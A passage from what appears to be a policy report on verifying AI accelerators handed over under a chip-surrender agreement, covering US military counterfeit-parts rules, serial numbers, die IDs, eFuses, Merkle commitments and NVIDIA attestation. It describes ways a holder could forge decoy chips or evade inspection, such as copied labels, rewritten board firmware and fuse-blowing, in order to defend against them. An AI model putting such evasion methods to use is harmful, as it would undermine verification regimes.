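Inspection also becomes less effective as counterfeiters learn how it works. Inspectors used to detect false coatings by wiping parts with acetone, which dissolved them. In 2009 Sharpe's company documented a new coating that resisted acetone and looked like the manufacturer's finish. In 2011 it described a way to remove markings without recoating the part, and a way to recondition ceramic surfaces. Vivek Kamath, who ran Raytheon's supply chain, told the committee that by the time his company had worked out how to test for one kind of counterfeit, the counterfeiters had found a way around the test. A state trying to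 keep thousands of accelerators could do at least as well as these commercial fraudsters, who were working on cheap parts.

### New rules on sources, costs and reporting

The Missile Defense Agency had already changed how it bought parts. From 2006 on, it recorded seven incidents involving about 1,300 counterfeit parts and traced all of them to distributors that the manufacturers had not authorized. In June 2009 its director, Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, required contractors to buy only from original manufacturers or their authorized distributors. If neither could supply a part, a contractor had to get the agency's approval and then inspect the part intensively, with X-rays, chemical tests for false coatings and a check of the die.

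The agency also visited 51 independent distributors and rated 61% of them moderate or high risk. Its inspectors looked at how each company managed its stock and whether its paperwork could show that parts were authentic, so the agency could also judge a part by the company selling it.

Congress applied a similar approach to the whole Department of Defense. Levin and McCain, the committee's chairman and senior Republican, proposed an amendment to the fiscal 2012 defense authorization act, and President Obama signed the act with a revised version of the amendment on December 31, 2011. The provision, section 818, directed the department to require its contractors to buy parts still in production from manufacturers, authorized dealers or suppliers that buy only from those sources. For parts no longer in production, contractors had to use suppliers that met the department's standards for trust.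 Nextgov also noted requirements to trace and test parts.

Section 818 generally barred contractors from charging the Defense Department for counterfeit parts or for the work of replacing them. Under some earlier contracts, the government had paid to replace counterfeits that a contractor had failed to notice. In the Missile Defense Agency's largest case, removing suspect memory chips from the mission computers of a missile interceptor cost about $2.7 million, which taxpayers initially paid. The law also required contractors to report suspect parts to the government and to GIDEP within 60 days, and it raised the maximum prison sentence for trafficking in counterfeit military goods to 20 years for a first offense.

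Section 818 also allowed customs officers to show manufacturers the full markings on suspicious chips again. Officers used to send manufacturers photographs of the chips, and the manufacturers could tell from the codes whether they were real. Customs had then begun blanking out the codes in the photographs. Brian Toohey, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, told the committee that this removed virtually the only way to identify a fake at the border.

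The Department of Defense turned the main duties into contract clauses. A 2014 clause requires its larger contractors to run a system for detecting and avoiding counterfeits. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publisher, quotes the clause's definition of a counterfeit as an "unlawful or unauthorized reproduction, substitution, or alteration" that someone has knowingly misrepresented. The definition covers used parts sold as new and false serial numbers, so it would fit most of the decoys a holder might surrender. A 2016 clause set the order of preferred sources, and a 2019 clause extended reporting to contractors for other federal agencies.

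### Did the rules work?

Public evidence cannot show whether fewer counterfeits now reach military equipment. The longest series of counts comes from ERAI, a private company that collects reports of suspect parts from the electronics industry. ERAI recorded 768 suspect counterfeit and nonconforming parts in 2022 and 786 in 2023. Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report* gives 1,055 for 2024, the most since 2015, and describes this as a 25% increase, although ERAI's figure for 2023 implies 34%. ERAI then reported a fall in 2025.

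These figures do not measure how many fakes are in US defense supply. They include parts that fail to meet their specifications without being counterfeit, and Supply Chain Connect's *ERAI's Annual Counterfeit Parts Report* (2025) says that about half the reports came from organizations outside the United States. A single batch can also distort the figures. According to ERAI's *2025 Annual Report*, one batch of counterfeit fan assemblies the US government reported in 2024 made "Other" the largest category of parts that year.

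Even an accurate count of reports would not show whether the rules worked. If the law persuaded more companies to inspect parts and report fakes, the number of reports would rise even as the number of fakes in service fell. A drop in reports could mean only that companies had stopped looking. Measuring the effect would require testing a random sample of parts from military stores, then doing the same some years later. No such study appears to be public.

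The case for buying from authorized sources is stronger, because all seven of the Missile Defense Agency's incidents involved unauthorized distributors. The hearing record does not include how many parts the agency bought from each kind of source, so we can't calculate the difference in risk from it, but a large difference is likely. The agency learned of its largest case in September 2010, after the new policy had begun, but the contract was about ten years old and did not contain the new clause.

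Many people at the hearing blamed obsolescence. A weapon may be in service for 18 years but use a chip that was in production for only 18 months, so contractors have to look for old stock on the open market. Obsolescence explains only part of the trade, because Supply Chain Connect reports that parts still available from authorized dealers are not significantly less likely to be suspect. Some buyers evidently go to the open market for parts they could get from an authorized dealer, perhaps because of price or delivery times.

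Recent prosecutions show that counterfeits kept reaching the military after the rules changed. In May 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy, who ran dozens of companies in Florida and New Jersey, to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco networking equipment, some of which ended up in military systems. According to the Department of Justice, counterfeiters in China had modified older, cheaper devices to pass as newer ones, sometimes adding components to defeat the checks that Cisco's software used to authenticate the hardware. A holder could try something similar with an accelerator that reports its own model.

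In another case that year, a California contractor, Steve Kim, pleaded guilty to selling counterfeit fan assemblies to the Defense Logistics Agency. He had made false labels and, when the agency asked where the fans came from, supplied fake paperwork. The requirement to trace parts did not stop him from selling them, though the false documents became evidence against him. We can't tell from convictions like these how many other frauds succeeded, or whether the threat of prison deterred anyone.

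### How far the comparison with surrendered chips holds

A buyer's most effective protection is choosing the seller, but a receiving body has to accept chips from their holder, who has a reason to cheat. Its position is closest to that of a Missile Defense Agency contractor that needs a part only an independent distributor can supply, and so has to examine the part itself. That contractor can still refuse to buy from a bad distributor, whereas a receiving body that turned away a holder it suspected would leave the chips with that holder.

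Penalties also work differently in a surrender program. A defense contractor that must replace counterfeits at its own expense has a reason to inspect parts before using them, but a chip holder already knows which of its units are fake. If the only consequence of a failed test were having to deliver a genuine chip, a holder that tried a decoy would lose little more than the decoy's cost. A surrender program would need a larger penalty, such as a fine well above the chip's value or a full inspection of everything else the holder had delivered.

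Some of the military's worst problems with counterfeit parts would not arise in a surrender of AI chips. A weapon has to work for years, so the Missile Defense Agency worries about used chips that pass every test and fail later. O'Reilly did not want a $2 part to compromise a $12 million interceptor. A body receiving surrendered chips expects them to be used and need not care how much longer they would have lasted. Much of what the Senate inquiry counted as counterfeit was used parts sold as new. In a surrender, handing over used chips would not be fraud if they were the declared ones.

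The inquiry's numbers are therefore almost no help in estimating how many surrendered chips would be fake. They cover sellers looking for profit, include used parts, and count only fakes that someone noticed. They do support the narrower conclusion that experienced companies with expert staff accepted fakes that simple checks could have caught, because they relied on someone else's inspection, tested too few parts or let the seller choose the sample.

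Accelerators are also far easier to check one at a time. Defense contractors buy enormous numbers of cheap components, and Raytheon alone issues hundreds of thousands of purchase orders a year. Testing every two-dollar transistor would be impractical, but H100s cost about $31,000 each, which would justify testing every unit. H100s are recent products, so NVIDIA should still have its production records, whereas the maker of a 20-year-old chip may have closed or left the business.

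The defense cases suggest that it is worth asking the manufacturer whether chips are authentic. L-3 once bought chips marked as Lattice Semiconductor products, along with a test report that described them as authentic. When another company had trouble recoating the leads with tin, L-3 asked Lattice, which said the chips were counterfeit. Only a few companies design frontier accelerators, so a body receiving surrendered chips could send each company a list of every serial number it had received and ask for each chip's model, date of manufacture and first buyer.

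A correct answer from the maker would confirm only that the number was real. Sharpe described a recent counterfeit whose only marking error was the date code. He thought it would probably have passed the manufacturer's check of a photograph if the date had been right. A holder that copied a genuine label onto another chip would avoid that risk, and NVIDIA would confirm the serial number while the real H100 was still running in the holder's data center.

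## Serial numbers on labels, in firmware and in the silicon

The serial number a maker can look up is one of several numbers on an accelerator. Different companies write them at different stages of manufacture, and the ones deeper in the hardware are harder to copy than a sticker.

### Labels on the server and the module

The outermost serial number is on the box and the server. The server maker, such as Supermicro or Dell, prints it, and anyone with a barcode scanner can read it. It identifies the chassis, so it stays the same even if a technician replaces every accelerator inside.

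Anyone with a label printer can copy the serial number on a label, so a correct label on a server proves only that whoever printed it knew a valid number. Quartz's *Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell how its advanced AI chips ended up in China* relays a report by the news site The Information that smugglers expecting an inspection have copied the serial numbers of Supermicro servers onto other servers. The claim comes from one unnamed person close to Supermicro. OODA Loop's summary of the same report adds that five people involved in smuggling said they had so far evaded detection in Supermicro's inspections.

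Every NVIDIA GPU (graphics processing unit, the company's term for its accelerators) has its own sticker with a serial number and a barcode, according to a company guide (NVIDIA, 2023). On a card, the sticker is on the rear plate, near the bracket that fixes the card to the server. The guide's sample numbers have 13 digits. A holder could copy or move this label, as with the stickers in the alleged dummy-server scheme, but it is more useful to an inspector than the server's label because it is attached to the accelerator itself.

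### Numbers reported by software

An inspector who plugs the accelerator into a computer can read a second copy of the serial number. The usual tool is nvidia-smi, a monitoring program that queries the accelerator through NVIDIA's driver. In the program's manual, NVIDIA defines three identifiers:

- The serial number matches the one printed on the board. Where one board holds several GPUs, they may share it.
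- The UUID, or universally unique identifier, belongs to the GPU and matches no physical label.
- The PDI, or per-device identifier, is a 64-bit number that NVIDIA guarantees to be unique.

AMD's management software returns similar information about the company's accelerator boards, including the model number, product serial number and manufacturer's name.

The serial number can also be read without an operating system. Many servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the hardware. NVIDIA's guide explains how to find GPU serial numbers through the controllers in Dell, HPE and Lenovo machines. OpenBMC, an open-source project that develops software for these controllers, lists 37 items that an NVIDIA GPU can report, including its serial number, part numbers, build date and the version of its firmware, the software stored on the device. A forger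 who changed the serial number would also have to make the build date and part numbers fit it.

A gaming card is unlikely to pass even this simple check. In the forum thread *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a user who looked through published nvidia-smi output concluded that NVIDIA's GeForce gaming cards always report their serial number as "N/A".

NVIDIA's manual doesn't specify where the serial number is stored. It is probably in the InfoROM, which the manual describes as a small, persistent store of configuration data on the GPU's board. NVIDIA's Jetson modules, small computers for robots and other devices, have a comparable board memory that holds the same number as the module's sticker, according to their developer guide. In *Tegra 2 factory-installed UUID/Chip ID?*, stevewbcyv, a customer asking about a Jetson, rejected the values in that memory as a way to identify a device because they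 are writable.

A holder could falsify the reported number in the computer or on the board. OODA Loop's summary mentions smugglers who altered serial numbers in the servers' operating systems. That method works when inspectors visit a data center and read what the owner's computer displays. It fails if the receiving body moves the accelerator to its own computer, with a driver it obtained from NVIDIA.

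The holder would then have to change the number stored on the board. NVIDIA calls the serial number and the UUID immutable, but its manual does not explain what would stop someone from rewriting them. The manual mentions a checksum on the InfoROM, a short value calculated from the contents to detect accidental damage, but this gives little protection against a forger who can recalculate it after an edit.

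A correct serial number, read on a trusted computer, is therefore good evidence about the board but weak evidence about the silicon. The UUID and PDI might be better evidence about the silicon, since NVIDIA describes them as belonging to the GPU. If they come from the die, they would stay with the package when it is moved to a new board. A repair shop could find out by moving an H100 package to another board and checking which numbers moved with it.

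### The model code

Accelerators usually connect to a server through PCI Express, a standard that requires every device to report a vendor code and a model code. NVIDIA's vendor code is 0x10de. The H100's two main forms have different model codes, 0x2330 for the flat module, which NVIDIA calls SXM5, and 0x2331 for the plug-in card.

In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a buyer of second-hand H100 cards found that they reported 0x2330, the module's code. Each card also had a "warranty void if removed" sticker over one screw, which the buyer had not seen on factory-sealed cards. The buyer asked whether the cards were counterfeit or refurbished.

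The reply left the question open. It included instructions for checking cryptographically that the chip was a real H100, and a warning that the check would also succeed if someone had unsoldered a module's package and got it working on a card. Such a transplant would explain the code if the code comes from the package rather than the board. But nobody in the thread reported opening a card, so this is only a possibility.

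NVIDIA sets the model code, probably in the die's fuses, the board's firmware or both. A correct code is modest evidence of the model, because a forger who can change the name an accelerator reports may also be able to change the code. A wrong code is more informative, because an honest holder should be able to explain it, for instance with a repair record. NVIDIA's software also reports separate part numbers for the board and the GPU, so an inspector can check whether they belong together.

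### What the electronic chip ID encodes

The innermost number is the electronic chip ID (ECID), which is in the die itself. The engineering body IEEE gave ECIDs a common format in 2013, in its standard IEEE 1149.1-2013. According to an article in IEEE-USA InSight, the number records where the die was made, which wafer it came from and its position on that wafer. A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a factory makes many dies at once.

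NVIDIA has not published the format for the H100 in its public manuals, but an older NVIDIA design gives a good idea of what such a number contains. The source code of U-Boot, an open-source program that starts up small computers, assembles the ID of several Tegra chips, which NVIDIA made for mobile devices. The ID has 64 bits in seven fields:

| Field | Bits | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type | 4 | 16 |
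| Vendor | 4 | 16 |
| Factory | 6 | 64 |
| Wafer lot | 26 | About 67 million |
| Wafer | 6 | 64 |
| Horizontal position | 9 | 512 |
| Vertical position | 9 | 512 |

The lot field holds a five-character code of letters and digits, which allows about 60 million different codes. Two dies can't come from the same place on the same wafer, so each die gets a unique number without anyone keeping a count.

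The factory writes the number into each die during testing, while the die is still part of the wafer. The test machine touches each die with fine probes and has a record of its lot, wafer and position. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* reports that the company programs these values into one of its chips during the initial device test. Once the wafer has been cut up, the number is the easiest way to trace a die back to its origin.

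Makers have a commercial reason to do this. A 2017 product announcement in Electronic Products & Technology describes tracking a die from the wafer to its place of use as essential for correlating failures. If many chips from the edge of one wafer fail in customers' servers, for example, the maker can look for a fault in that part of the process.

The standard also allows makers to add the chip's speed and temperature grade to the ECID. C.J. Clark, who chaired the group that wrote the standard, told IEEE-USA InSight that this would virtually eliminate counterfeiting by remarking. Clark also ran Intellitech, which sells chip-testing technology, so he had an interest in the standard's success. He expected most digital chips to have such IDs within about five years of the standard's adoption. SC Magazine describes the use of these IDs as "far from universal", though it has become more common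 in complex chips such as processors.

### Why an eFuse can be corrupted but not freely rewritten

Chipmakers typically store the ECID in eFuses. An eFuse is a tiny conducting link that a strong pulse of current permanently alters, or "blows". The chip reads an intact link as 0 and a blown one as 1 (or the reverse, in some designs). Someone with the right electrical access could blow more links but could not restore a blown one.

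Suppose the wafer field contains the number 5, which is 000101 in binary. Blowing one more fuse could turn it into 7 (000111) or 13 (001101). It could not become 4 (000100), because that would require turning a 1 back into a 0. Blowing one or more fuses could produce only 15 of the 63 other six-bit values.

A forger can turn one ID into another only if the second has a 1 everywhere the first does. For two unrelated 64-bit IDs in which 0 and 1 are equally common, each position has a three-in-four chance of allowing the change. The chance that all 64 positions allow it is (3/4)⁶⁴, or about one in 100 million.

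Dies from the same lot, though, have IDs that differ only in the wafer and position fields. A forger could give a dead die from wafer 5 the ID of a working die from the same position on wafer 7 by blowing a single fuse. Someone with thousands of H100s, many from the same lots, could search for such pairs. One-way fuses therefore prevent most forgeries, but not all.

A chip designer can prevent this by storing every bit with its opposite. Each pair then reads 01 or 10, and blowing another fuse produces 11, which is invalid. The designer can also disable the programming circuit for the ECID after the factory test. Some other fuses have to stay programmable for longer, because device makers burn their own keys into Tegra chips on the factory floor, as described in NVIDIA's *Factory Secure Key Provisioning*. NVIDIA's public manuals do not explain how it protects the ECID in its data-center chips.

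A holder might also corrupt an ECID to hide a chip it kept. If investigators later found the chip, they could not match it to one recorded as destroyed. But the altered number would probably not match any die the factory had made, which would reveal the tampering.

To write an arbitrary number, a forger has to rebuild the circuit. Naci Cankaya's post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, which also contains the most detailed published proposal for using ECIDs to track AI chips, explains that this means removing the packaging, altering the die with a focused ion beam (a tool that can cut and deposit material at microscopic scale), and repackaging it. Laboratories can look for signs of repackaging, and in principle for traces of the acid used to open the package, though Cankaya found no published work that demonstrates the acid test for this purpose. In an H100, the die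 also sits face down among its memory stacks, which would make the job harder. A state might do it for a few chips, but probably not for thousands.

### Can inspectors read the ECID on a shipped accelerator?

Published accounts tend to treat reading a chip's electronic ID (ECID) as easy. Cankaya describes an inspector connecting a standard adapter to four or five pins on the circuit board, without opening the package. These pins lead to the chip's test access port, which engineers usually call JTAG. According to the IEEE working group, the tester uses a clock signal and a mode signal to load an instruction into the chip one bit at a time. The instruction selects the ECID register, and the tester then reads out its contents in the same way. Clark told IEEE-USA InSight that the necessary tools cost less than $250.

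These accounts describe what the standard allows, but they do not establish that NVIDIA leaves the port open on the accelerators it sells. Chipmakers often lock test ports on finished products because an open port can expose secrets, and there appears to be no public confirmation that an outsider can read an H100's ECID this way. More broadly, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the hardware mechanisms in policy proposals remain largely unexamined from an engineering perspective.

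The usual software tools do not help with reading the ECID. It is not among the identifiers in the nvidia-smi manual or the 37 items in OpenBMC's list.

NVIDIA's other products suggest that access normally goes through the company's own software. For its automotive chips, NVIDIA's *System ECID Information* describes a 512-bit ECID that programs can read from a system-provided file if a configuration setting allows it. NVIDIA's *NvSys Structure Changes*, for the same chips, mentions a function that returns a hashed ECID, a scrambled version that nobody can reverse. NVIDIA's *efuse Utility* describes a tool for the company's networking chips that reads voltage values from fuses but works only while the device's firmware is running.

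None of these products is a data-center accelerator, so the evidence is indirect. A receiving body should still plan on needing NVIDIA's help until someone shows that it can do without it. It could test this cheaply by buying a few H100s and trying the test port before any surrender begins.

If the ECID can be read only through firmware, the ECID of an H100 whose firmware doesn't start can't be read. The receiving body would have to treat such a unit as unidentified rather than excuse the failure. It would also have to check that the firmware was NVIDIA's own, because altered firmware could return any number.

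Inspectors would also need an exact definition of the number they were reading. On NVIDIA's forum, a user called Alex15000 asked why two of the company's tools returned ECIDs of different values and lengths for the same Jetson board. According to the reply, one tool gets its value from the boot ROM, the permanent code that a chip runs first. Two inspectors using different tools could therefore mistake one chip for two. A hashed ID would cause a similar problem, because matching it to factory records would require hashing those records in the same way.

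### What identifies the memory

This numbering system is weakest for the memory stacks. OpenBMC's list has one entry each for the memory's vendor, part number and maximum capacity. These entries describe the accelerator's memory as a whole, not each stack, and none is a serial number.

The industry standard for HBM provides for an identification register inside each stack. An inspector would have to reach it through the compute die or through connections inside the package, and NVIDIA's monitoring tools do not appear to offer a way to do this. For now, software can show that an accelerator reports the right kind and amount of memory, but not that the stacks are the original ones. If a holder were able to replace them with others of the same type, every reported number would stay the same. The packaging plant could make such a swap detectable, once the registers can be read, by recording which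 stacks it put beside which die.

### Why the layers have to agree

Each number belongs to a different physical part, so a substitution usually leaves two of them in conflict. The table shows three numbers for each of four deliveries, assuming the inspector reads them on a trusted computer.

| What the holder delivers | Module label | Serial number stored on the board | ECID in the die |
|---|---|---|---|
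| A scrapped H100 with a copied label | Declared unit's | Scrapped unit's | Scrapped unit's |
| The same, with the board's memory rewritten | Declared unit's | Declared unit's | Scrapped unit's |
| The declared board with a dead package soldered to it | Declared unit's | Declared unit's | Dead package's |
| The declared unit, complete | Declared unit's | Declared unit's | Declared unit's |

Someone with a label printer can forge the serial number on the label, and someone who can edit the board's memory can change the one in firmware. Making all three numbers agree would also require altering the silicon or building something that imitates it. The forger would need several unrelated skills and would have to use each without making a mistake.

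Agreement among the numbers is much weaker evidence if the inspector reads them all through the same channel, because a falsified driver could show a matching serial number, UUID, model code and build date as easily as any one of them. The inspector should therefore read the label by eye, the board's number through one interface and the die's number through another, using equipment that the holder has never controlled.

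The inspector also needs to know which numbers belong together. A 13-digit serial number does not identify the wafer the die came from, so the second and third deliveries in the table would look normal to an inspector without a record of the declared unit's ECID. NVIDIA or its assembler could make that record most easily when it first switches on a finished module, because it can then read the ECID and write the serial number in one step.

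If a workshop legitimately replaces a failed package, the board keeps its serial number but has a different ECID. An honest holder would then fail the check unless the workshop had reported the change.

### Production records and the need for a trusted list

An ECID is useful only to someone who can look it up in a list of manufactured dies. Without that list, an inspector could not tell a real ECID from a plausible lot, wafer and position returned by a circuit costing a few dollars. The list needs to show at least which dies were made and the model of each. It also needs the module's serial number to identify a surrendered unit, and the buyer to trace a missing one.

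Scher and Thiergart suggest locating chips at some starting point, either through owners' reports and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keeping track of them. A list based on owners' reports will include any omissions or false entries the owners chose to make. Factory records are better evidence because the factory made them before anyone had a reason to cheat over a surrender.

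Cankaya argues that TSMC, which makes the dies for NVIDIA's accelerators, already has the records needed. Neither the United States nor China controls the company, so he thinks both could rely on its list. The title of his post presents the list's existence as certain, but the text says only that TSMC has one "in all likelihood". He infers this from the age of the ECID standard and from a factory's need to track yields and faults, and TSMC has not confirmed it.

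The inference is reasonable, since Texas Instruments' description and the announcement in Electronic Products & Technology both show that makers write die numbers during testing and use them later. But neither shows whether TSMC has kept an entry for every H100 die, or how much of the relevant data NVIDIA holds instead.

Cankaya's immediate worry is that someone could alter the records. He recounts that in August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, for allegedly stealing secrets of the company's newest manufacturing process. Investigators found that the suspects had photographed more than 1,000 confidential images from TSMC screens. Cankaya reasons that an insider with such access might also be able to delete the entries for smuggled chips.

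US prosecutors in one smuggling case are seeking the forfeiture of 50 H200s, according to Fortune (2026). If investigators read the ECIDs of chips like these, a production list could help them find the first buyer, but a defendant could argue in court that an insider might have edited the list.

### How a cryptographic commitment would work

Cankaya proposes that TSMC publish a short number calculated from its entire list. The number would reveal none of the entries, but any later change to the list would produce a different number. Cryptographers call this a commitment, and he suggests using a Merkle tree for it.

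The tree is built with a hash function, a calculation that turns any piece of data into a number of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to find different data with the same hash, or to work backward from a hash to data they cannot guess.

This example uses a list of four chips with the IDs 12, 26, 38 and 44, and a toy hash function simple enough to follow by hand. To hash an ID, the function multiplies it by 17 and keeps the last two digits. To combine two hashes, it adds three times the left one to seven times the right one and again keeps the last two digits.

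```
Root:                  36
                    /      \
Pairs:          06            74
               /  \          /  \
Hashes:      04    42      46    48
             |     |       |     |
Chip IDs:    12    26      38    44
```

For chip 38, 38 × 17 = 646, so its hash is 46. Combining it with its neighbor's hash, 48, gives 3 × 46 + 7 × 48 = 474, which reduces to 74. Combining the two pairs gives 3 × 6 + 7 × 74 = 536, so the number at the top, called the root, is 36. TSMC publishes only the root.

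Years later, an inspector reads the ID 38 from a surrendered chip and asks TSMC to prove that it is on the list. TSMC supplies 48, the hash of the neighboring chip, and 06, the combined hash of the other pair. The inspector calculates 46 from the ID, then uses 48 to get 74 and 06 to get 36. This matches the published root, so chip 38 was on the list when TSMC published the root. The inspector has not seen the IDs of the other three chips.

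Now suppose an insider changes 38 to 39 in the database to hide the chip. The hash of 39 is 63, the right-hand pair becomes 25, and the root becomes 93. Anyone who recalculates the root from the altered list will see that it is no longer 36. Deleting the entry would also change the root.

The toy function has only 100 possible results, so a forger could easily find a change that left the root at 36. A real function such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, so such a search is hopeless. The proofs stay short even for long lists, because each extra level doubles the number of chips the tree can hold. For 20 million chips, about as many as Epoch AI counted worldwide, a proof needs 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

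Unlike the example, a real scheme needs protection against guessed ECIDs. A lot contains a limited number of wafers and a wafer a limited number of dies, so someone who received the neighbor's hash as part of a proof could hash every likely ECID until one matched. TSMC could prevent this by adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing it.

Cankaya would have TSMC publish a new root whenever it added a batch of chips, without disclosing the size of the batch. Cleared inspectors could see individual entries if they needed to. He points to Certificate Transparency, a public system for logging the certificates that identify websites, which uses the same kind of tree and has recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013. That system provides proofs that each new version of a log still contains the old one. TSMC would need to provide similar proofs, so that it could not drop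 old chips from a new tree without being detected.

### What a commitment leaves unproved

The root fixes the list as it stood on the day of publication. If an insider had already removed 500 chips, the root would preserve the falsified version. This supports Cankaya's argument for publishing soon, before governments are in dispute over particular chips.

TSMC could also have left chips out deliberately. Cankaya calls this objection somewhat contrived, because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, and to pressure TSMC without any outsider or whistleblower noticing. This argument is persuasive for chips already made, but less so for future production, when a government preparing for a treaty would have an obvious motive. The proposal also does not cover accelerators from other factories, including those a state controls.

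The structure of ECIDs would make some omissions easier to find. A wafer of H100s has a known number of positions, so inspectors could ask TSMC to account for every one, including the dies that failed. A few missing chips would then appear as gaps. Inspectors could find a missing lot only by comparing the list with other evidence, such as purchases of blank wafers, because it would leave no gap within a wafer. The list would have to be complete for anyone to subtract the surrendered chips from production and learn how many remain.

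Publishing a root also does not oblige TSMC to disclose the list later. The company could refuse or lose the archive, and nobody can reconstruct the entries from the root. A treaty that relied on the list would need to require disclosure and have copies stored securely.

Even a complete and accurate list of dies covers only the beginning of a chip's life. TSMC may know that a die passed its tests, but other companies mount the package on a module, install the module in a server and sell the server. According to Quartz, NVIDIA doesn't usually sell its chips directly to customers. Somebody has to connect the die's number to the module's serial number, and then to each buyer.

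Cankaya cites a 2019 scheme by Zhang and Guin in which each company in the supply chain would cryptographically sign the ECID together with a record of the handover, creating a trail from the factory to the data center. The scheme would work best for new chips, because the companies that handled existing chips did not sign anything at the time. For existing chips, NVIDIA and the server makers could at least publish commitments to their own records, including which ECID belongs to which module serial number.

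The number also remains easy to copy once someone has read it. A holder could read the ECID of a genuine H100, keep the chip, and build a decoy that returns the same number when an inspector asks. The decoy's ID would be on TSMC's list, and the proof would check out. The inspector could catch the decoy only if the genuine chip held something it can use but never reveals, such as a secret key.

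## Cryptographic keys and physical fingerprints

A decoy can repeat a chip's ECID once someone has read it, but a secret key never leaves the chip. The inspector sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and the chip uses the key to calculate a reply. The inspector can check the reply without knowing the key, and sends a different challenge each time.

This is possible because the keys come in pairs. The private key stays in the chip, which uses it to produce the replies, known as signatures. The inspector checks them with the public key, which anyone may have. RSA, a widely used signature method, can be worked by hand with small numbers. Suppose a chip's private key is 7, its public key is 3, and both are used with the number 33. To sign the challenge 5, the chip raises 5 to the seventh power, which gives 78,125, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. The inspector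 raises 14 to the third power, which gives 2,744, and also divides by 33. The remainder is 5, the original challenge, so the signature is correct.

A decoy that recorded this exchange could reply to 5 with 14. If the next challenge is 8, the correct reply is 2, so the recording is useless. A forger could find the private key in this example by trying every number up to 33, but real keys are far too long for that.

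### Attestation on an NVIDIA accelerator, step by step

NVIDIA introduced attestation on the H100 for confidential computing, which lets a customer process sensitive data on a cloud provider's machine without the provider seeing it. Attestation gives the customer proof that the GPU is genuine before they send it any data. A receiving body could use the same proof to authenticate surrendered chips.

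NVIDIA has published only an outline of the system. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, filled in much of the rest by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100. In a surrender, the steps would be:

1. **Manufacture.** Before the chip leaves the factory, the manufacturer burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into fuses on the die. Only a security processor inside the GPU can use it. NVIDIA also signs a certificate, a statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.
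2. **Setup.** The receiving body installs the accelerator in a computer whose main processor supports Intel TDX or AMD SEV, two technologies that isolate a program from the rest of the machine. Staff switch on the GPU's confidential mode and reset it.
3. **Start-up.** Permanent code in the GPU loads the firmware and checks NVIDIA's signature on it. The GPU then combines its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to make a second pair of keys, the attestation keys. The device identity key signs a certificate for them.
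4. **Certificate chain.** The checking software, called the verifier, collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. Each one vouches for the one below it, up to a root certificate that NVIDIA signed itself. Anyone can make a self-signed certificate, so the verifier discards the root it received and uses its own trusted copy.
5. **Revocation check.** The verifier asks NVIDIA's online service whether the company has canceled any of the certificates.
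6. **Challenge and signed reply.** The verifier sends a random number and asks for an attestation report. The GPU returns 64 records, most of them hashes of its firmware and settings, and signs the report with the private attestation key.
7. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of the driver and firmware.

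*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account by the same team, describes step 3 slightly differently. In that account, the measurements that go into the attestation keys come from security fuses configured at manufacture. The GPU's own code is closed, so outsiders cannot fully verify such details.

The challenge in step 6 is 32 bytes long in the format used by Intel's attestation service, which passes the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA for checking (Intel, 2026). There are 2²⁵⁶ possible challenges, so a holder could not record the replies in advance. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs per request, so 10,000 H100s would need at least 1,250 requests.

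Confidential mode disables the JTAG test port, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). An inspector would therefore need the mode switched off to read the ECID through that port.

### What a valid reply proves

Intel's sample result for two Blackwell GPUs lists a 48-digit device identifier for each, along with the hardware model "GB100", the status of its certificates and confirmation that the random number matched. This is strong evidence that a particular NVIDIA die took part in the exchange. The result could not have come from an A100 in an H100's housing, an empty board or a dead package.

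The result identifies the model less exactly, because GB100 is the name of a silicon design, not a product such as the B200. The H100, H200 and H800 also share a design, so a label of this kind would probably not distinguish them. The result is also little evidence of the chip's condition. A GPU has to start its firmware and run its security processors to sign a report, but much of its computing hardware could still be faulty.

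The proof also authenticates only the die, so a package moved to another board would still attest successfully. The receiving body should therefore check the board's serial number against the device identifier. This requires a record of which serial numbers and identifiers belong together, which NVIDIA may have. If not, holders could submit an attestation for each accelerator when they declare it, so the receiving body would know which certificate to expect at delivery. That would prevent a later substitution but would not reveal a false pairing the holder had already made.

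All of this depends on NVIDIA. Intel lets customers run the verifier on their own premises, but even the local version gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. More seriously, anyone able to sign with NVIDIA's certificate keys could issue valid certificates to decoys. If the United States surrendered accelerators to an international body that included China, China might object that Washington could compel NVIDIA to issue such certificates. NVIDIA could partly answer this objection by publishing a commitment to its list of existing device certificates before negotiations began, as TSMC could for its list of dies.

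### Which accelerators have usable keys

NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 for confidential computing. Intel's software also accepts the B100, but Intel names only the H100 and B200 as GPUs that it and its customers have validated. The attestation procedure for a single Blackwell GPU is identical to the one for Hopper, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

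Some other NVIDIA chips cannot do this, and others may not be able to. The A100 belongs to the Ampere generation, which came before Hopper. A reply in a late-2024 forum thread, *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, described Ampere's version as a proof of concept and attestation as "effectively just Hopper". Some Blackwell chips now support attestation too. The GB10 in NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, does not support confidential computing, although a reply in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* described this as specific to the GB10. NVIDIA's list of supported products does not include the H800 or the H20, another model for the Chinese market. These chips may still have keys, so a receiving body would have to ask NVIDIA or test one.

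If inspectors excuse A100s from attestation, a holder that has declared A100s can deliver decoys instead and face only the weaker checks. A holder might also try to register H100s as A100s, but an inspector could catch that at the declaration stage by looking at the accelerators.

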